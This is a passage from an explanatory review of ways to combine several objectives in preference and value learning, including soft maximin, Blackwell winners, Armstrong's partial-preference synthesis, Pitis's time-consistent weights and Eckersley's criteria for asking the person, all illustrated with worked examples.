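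Under this rule, changing the units of the scores can change which option wins. Suppose a late film with snacks scores 10 for comfort and −2 for health, and a dull evening scores 1 and 0. The film gets about −4.0 and the dull evening 0.7, so the dull evening wins. If the modeller divides every score by 10, the film gets 0.47 and the dull evening 0.10, so the film wins. In a weighted sum, dividing every score by the same positive number never changes the ranking.

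Smith and colleagues tested the rule on programs that learned four small tasks, such as carrying bottles across a grid. Each task had a main objective and a safety objective, which penalised side effects such as broken bottles. They compared the rule with an existing method that first secures a set level of safety and then pursues the main objective. They judged performance by a weighted total in which one unit of safety counted as much as 10 to 50 units of the main objective. The table gives average scores over 5,000 rounds of learning. The plain sum in its last column uses safety scores multiplied by 100.

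| Task | Soft maximin | Safety threshold | Plain sum | Plain sum, safety × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles that break | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 6.05 |
| Bottles that don't break | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 27.42 |
| Opening and closing doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 | 3.95 |
| Pushing a box (Sokoban) | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 | 10.86 |

With the scores at their original scale, soft maximin beat the threshold method on three tasks but failed badly on the fourth, Sokoban. Multiplying the safety scores by 10 raised its Sokoban result from −10.29 to 10.92. By the end of training, the best of the new rules performed about as well as the threshold method, so its advantage was that it made fewer mistakes while learning.

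The last column suggests that a good exchange rate can matter as much as the choice of rule. With safety multiplied by 100, the plain sum scored higher than the original-scale threshold method on all four tasks, though only narrowly on three. It came within about 10% of original-scale soft maximin on the first three tasks and scored far higher on Sokoban. Soft maximin also improved with rescaling: with safety divided by 10, it scored 8.29 on the doors task, more than twice the plain sum's 3.95. However, a designer would not know which multiplier to pick before seeing the scores. The tests measured how programs learn, and they give no evidence about which compromise a person would want.

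### Acceptable combinations of scores

Bhatia and colleagues offer another way to avoid a fixed exchange rate. The designer specifies a target set of all acceptable combinations of scores. For a car, an acceptable policy might have to win at least 40% of comparisons on comfort and at least 40% on speed.

The scores here are chances of winning, so the method needs only comparisons on each criterion. It also allows mixtures, such as following one policy half the time and another the other half. The Blackwell winner, which takes its name from David Blackwell's work on games with several kinds of payoff, is the mixture π that minimises

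v(π) = the largest distance, over all rivals, between π's scores against that rival and the target set

Suppose the person requires a choice to win at least 40% of comparisons on both comfort and health, with ties counting as half a win. The sofa always loses to the gym on health, so it falls 40 percentage points short, and the gym falls equally short on comfort. Tossing a coin between them each evening wins at least 25% of comparisons on each aim against either option. This is 15 points short, and no other mixture does better.

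Adding the walk as an option doesn't change the answer. The walk always loses to the sofa on comfort and to the gym on health, even if only narrowly, so giving it any share of the evenings makes the worst result worse. Like the Borda count, the method records which option won, not by how much. It therefore suits someone who is unsure of their comparisons better than someone who is sure of them all.

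With a suitable target set, the Blackwell winner can reproduce the result of any weighted combination of the criteria. Bhatia and colleagues proved that some target sets have a winner that no weighting singles out. If the target set is convex, finding the winner is a convex problem. The number of comparisons the method needs grows with the square of the number of options but only in proportion to the number of criteria.

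The driving study compared five policies, A to E. The 50 people who rated the importance of the criteria also compared every pair of policies, overall and on each criterion: less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash. Policy C was the overall favourite and also came first under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried, including the participants' own.

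The researchers chose two target sets before collecting the data. The first required a low risk of collision, and the second also set a joint standard for aggressiveness and collision risk. Each set produced a mixture that switched between policies at random as the car drove. The first mixture, R1, spread its time over all five policies, while the second, R2, followed policy E 65% of the time and policy C 31%.

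In a second round, 41 people judged the mixtures. Of these, 66% preferred R2 to C, but 71% preferred C to R1. A one-sided test gave a probability of about 3% that R2 would do this well if people were really split evenly or favoured C. Since the researchers tested two mixtures and needed only one to succeed, the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

The study shows that a single option that ranks best under every weighting tried can still lose to a mixture. The outcome depends heavily on the target set, since one reasonable choice beat the favourite and another lost to it. A majority of 41 people can prefer a mixture for many different reasons, so the result doesn't show that any one of them was balancing the five criteria. For a single person, the natural test would be a month of alternating evenings.

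### Armstrong's synthesis

All of these methods assume that every option already has a score for each aim. Armstrong starts with only partial preferences, which are single judgements such as "the walk is better than the sofa", each with a weight for its strength. The goal is to combine many such judgements, some of them contradictory, into one utility function.

Armstrong first turned each judgement into a normalised utility function over all options and added these up. In *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, he explains why this failed. Suppose the person judges the walk better than the sofa, the sofa better than the gym, and the walk better than the gym, each with weight 1. Under this method, the first two judgements put the walk 1 point above the gym. Adding the third raises the gap to 2, although the first two already imply it. An option could also score higher than a better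 one just by appearing in more comparisons.

The replacement treats each judgement as pulling two options towards a certain distance apart. For a judgement of weight w that x is better than y, the penalty is

w × (w − (U(x) − U(y)))²

and the final utility function U minimises the total penalty. In the example, let each neighbouring pair be d apart, so that the walk is 2d above the gym. The penalty is 2(1 − d)² + (1 − 2d)², which is smallest when d is 2/3. The walk ends up 4/3 above the gym, a compromise between the 2 that the first two judgements imply and the 1 in the third.

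*Full toy model for preference learning* applies this to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes, called rubes, and blue eggs, called bleggs, from a conveyor belt into bins. The synthesis goes through several stages:

1. The robot judges a rube in the rube bin better than one in the blegg bin with weight 20. It judges the rube bin better than the floor, and the floor better than the blegg bin, with weight 12 each. These don't fit together, since 12 + 12 is more than 20. Minimising the penalty puts each step at about 10.46.
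2. The robot has the matching preferences about bleggs, each weaker by 3, which gives a step of about 8.60. It also has some weak preferences about objects on the conveyor belt.
3. One meta-preference, with weight 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. The two conveyor-belt preferences have weights of 2 and 1, so this removes both.
4. Another, with weight 1, is that rubes and bleggs should count equally. It moves every rube weight down by 1 and every blegg weight up by 1. Minimising the penalty again gives about 9.84 for rubes and 9.22 for bleggs, which are closer but still not equal. A weight of 1.5 would have made them equal.
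5. A third meta-preference concerns the method itself. The robot's answers vary with the wording of the question, and it wants inconsistent answers to count for less. Its influence depends on its weight compared with a default weight for the standard method.

A person could use the same procedure to say that comfort takes priority too often, which would lower the weights of the judgements about comfort without deleting any. The procedure can also protect the aim that is doing worst, if the person wants this, because Armstrong allows some preferences to be combined through a smoothed minimum instead of a sum.

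The designer has to choose how several of the steps work, including the default weight in the last step. Another choice is to use a judgement's weight to measure both how much better one option is than another and how important it is to rank them correctly. Armstrong thinks these usually go together in humans, but a person can be completely sure that a dry walk is slightly better than a wet one.

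The problem of scale also arises when no judgement connects two groups of options. Armstrong sets the average utility of each group to the same value. Suppose the sofa is 3 points better than a bath, a run is 2 points better than the gym, and the person has never compared resting with exercising. With both averages at zero, the sofa gets 1.5 and the run gets 1, so the sofa wins. Now add an icy swim that is 4 points worse than the gym. Resetting the exercise group's average to zero raises the run to 2.67, which beats the sofa. Armstrong calls some of the values this step produces "very odd", and says working through the model suggested there may be a cleaner way to combine preferences.

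### Aims with different time horizons

Pitis shows that adding up aims that discount the future at different rates can go wrong even when each aim is consistent on its own. In his example, a person chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and each day of delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3, and each day of delay reduces its value by 10%.

| Plan | Value today |
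|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same table, so they play again and put off work for another day. They end up playing every day, which is the worst plan of the four.

Pitis proved that no fixed weights can solve this in general. To be consistent over time, the person's overall preferences need a single discount factor of their own. But that factor would have to be 0.5 a day when two plans differ only in play and 0.9 a day when they differ only in work, and it can't be both. The ordinary weighted sum would work if the two aims had the same discount factor.

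The solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each day, the person multiplies the weight of each aim by that aim's discount factor. Both weights start at 1, so after a day of play they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working every day from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing for one more day and then working every day is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the person goes to work as planned. The learner has to store only one extra number for each aim.

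This consistency means that the first day's preferences govern every later day. The weight on play keeps shrinking relative to work, and a person who later comes to value an occasional day off can't take one. Pitis therefore proposes letting the old weights fade gradually as new ones replace them. In a simulation where the person slowly comes to want a day of play every ten days, the original plan is worth 3.20 by the first day's preferences. With weights that fade slowly, the person plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth only slightly less by the same preferences, at 3.11. How fast the weights should fade is a question about values, much like whether a planner has authority over the person who later has to carry out the plan.

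### When to hand the choice back

A learner that is unsure how to combine the aims can ask the person to choose. Eckersley suggests taking the option most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by some margin, and otherwise asking for supervision.

Suppose the weight on comfort is uniformly distributed between 0.3 and 0.6 in the learner's model, and the options have their original scores. If the only options are the sofa and the gym, the gym is best with probability 2/3 and the sofa with probability 1/3. The difference of 1/3 is below a required margin of 0.5, so the learner asks. If the walk is also available, it is best at every weight in the range, so the learner can recommend it without asking, even though the uncertainty about the weights is unchanged.

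A margin of probability does not measure how serious a mistake would be. A mistake about one evening does little harm, and the person can choose differently tomorrow. When a mistake would be large or irreversible, such as giving up a career for the sake of health, the learner should ask the person even if it is fairly confident.

Sometimes the learner is unsure about the rule rather than the weights. If the walk scores 4 on both aims, it is the best option under soft maximin but not under any weighted sum. More trade-off questions about weights won't resolve this, so the learner should ask whether the person would accept an evening that is mediocre on both aims to avoid one that does nothing for health or nothing for comfort.

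More data cannot remove every conflict either. If a person holds three judgements that form a cycle, any single ranking must violate at least one of them. The learner's probabilities of violating the three must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/3 or more. Eckersley proves more generally that in a cycle of n judgements, at least one has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. The learner needs to show the person all three judgements together, since asking about one pair at a time would only produce the cycle again.

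As Eckersley notes, a person who can't decide may be torn rather than indifferent. A torn person may want to make the choice themselves, and it helps them to see that choosing the sofa gives up 10 points of health, while choosing the gym gives up 10 points of comfort. The learner should then ask whether their answer applies only to tonight or also to similar evenings in future, because they may not have meant one hard choice to set a permanent exchange rate between health and comfort.
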